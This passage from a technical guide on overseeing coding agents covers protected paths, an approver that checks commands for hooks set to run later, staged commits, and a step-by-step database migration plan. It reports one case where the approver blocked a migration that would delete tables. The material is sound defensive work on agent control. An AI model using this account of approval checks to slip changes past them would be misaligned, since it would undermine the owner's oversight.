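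Several harnesses give these files extra protection, because an edit to the agent's settings or the user's shell startup script could change what the agent is allowed to do next. Claude Code never automatically approves writes to what Anthropic calls protected paths, unless the user bypasses permission checks. An earlier version of its documentation lists `.git`, `.vscode` and the agent's own `.claude` folder among these paths. The scientific computing system described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) lets agents edit a user's workflow and data folders freely but requires the user's approval for any other write in the home folder.

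CAPER's approver also has instructions to look for anything a command sets up to run later, during an installation, build, Git commit or startup. On SABER's tasks of this type, harmful outcomes fell from 20.4% without approval to 7.4% with it.

The trial run doesn't reveal what a new hook will do unless something triggers the hook. To trigger new hooks, the harness can make a Git commit, build the project and restart the application in the sealed copy, then include the effects in the report. The reviewer should also see what will start each hook, when, and with which passwords. The trigger inventory already contains most of this information.

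### Committing in steps

Committing a proposal fires the triggers that staging held back. If the harness copies all the files at once, the server may restart, the migration tool may change the database, and a push may start a deployment, in an order nobody chose.

One of CAPER's test cases shows why separating these actions is useful. A user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also deletes three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then read the migration script, backed up the database and ran only that script, which left the tables intact.

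A larger change needs more steps. Suppose the bookshop stores prices in dollars in a `price` column, and an agent proposes to store them in cents in a new `price_cents` column. The proposal changes the code and the database, and adds a setting that controls which column the code uses. The agent's first migration adds the new column and deletes the old one. The owner asks the agent to leave the deletion for a later proposal, because the old code can't run without `price`.

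The following sequence combines the precautions above, and no one has tested it with agents. The owner can stop after any step.

| Step | What it may set off | State of the site if the owner stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Merge the proposal with the live files in the private copy, test it and approve the result | Nothing live | Unchanged |
| 2. Back up the database and check that the backup can be restored | An upload, if backups go to the cloud | Unchanged |
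| 3. Add an empty `price_cents` column | A short wait for other database users | The old code ignores the column |
| 4. Add the setting, with `price` selected | A restart, or a reload of the settings | The old code ignores the setting |
| 5. Switch the server to a folder containing the new code | One restart, and the new start-up code | The site still reads `price`, but saves new prices in both columns |
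| 6. Copy the existing prices into `price_cents` and compare the columns | Extra load on the database | The site still reads `price` |
| 7. Select `price_cents` in the setting | A restart or reload | The site uses cents, and changing the setting back reverses this |
| 8. Delete `price`, after a separate approval | Errors in any program that still reads it | Only the backup has the old column |

The harness should first rehearse the steps in the private copy, including running the old code with the new column. On the live system, it checks before each step that the files and the database are as the previous step left them. It also logs each completed step so that it doesn't repeat one after a crash. If the owner returns to the old code after step 5, that code will save new prices only in `price`, so step 6 has to run again before anyone selects `price_cents`.

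Automatic tools can run these steps out of order. If the application runs every migration it finds at startup, as a Spring Boot project with Flyway does, the script for step 8 must stay out of the project until step 8. Otherwise the restart in step 5 would delete the old column. If pushing to GitHub deploys the site, the push belongs at step 5, and the workflow shouldn't apply migrations of its own.

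Step 8 should wait until the shop has run for several days without the old column. Restoring the backup from step 2 after that would bring back `price`, but it would also erase every order customers had placed since the backup.
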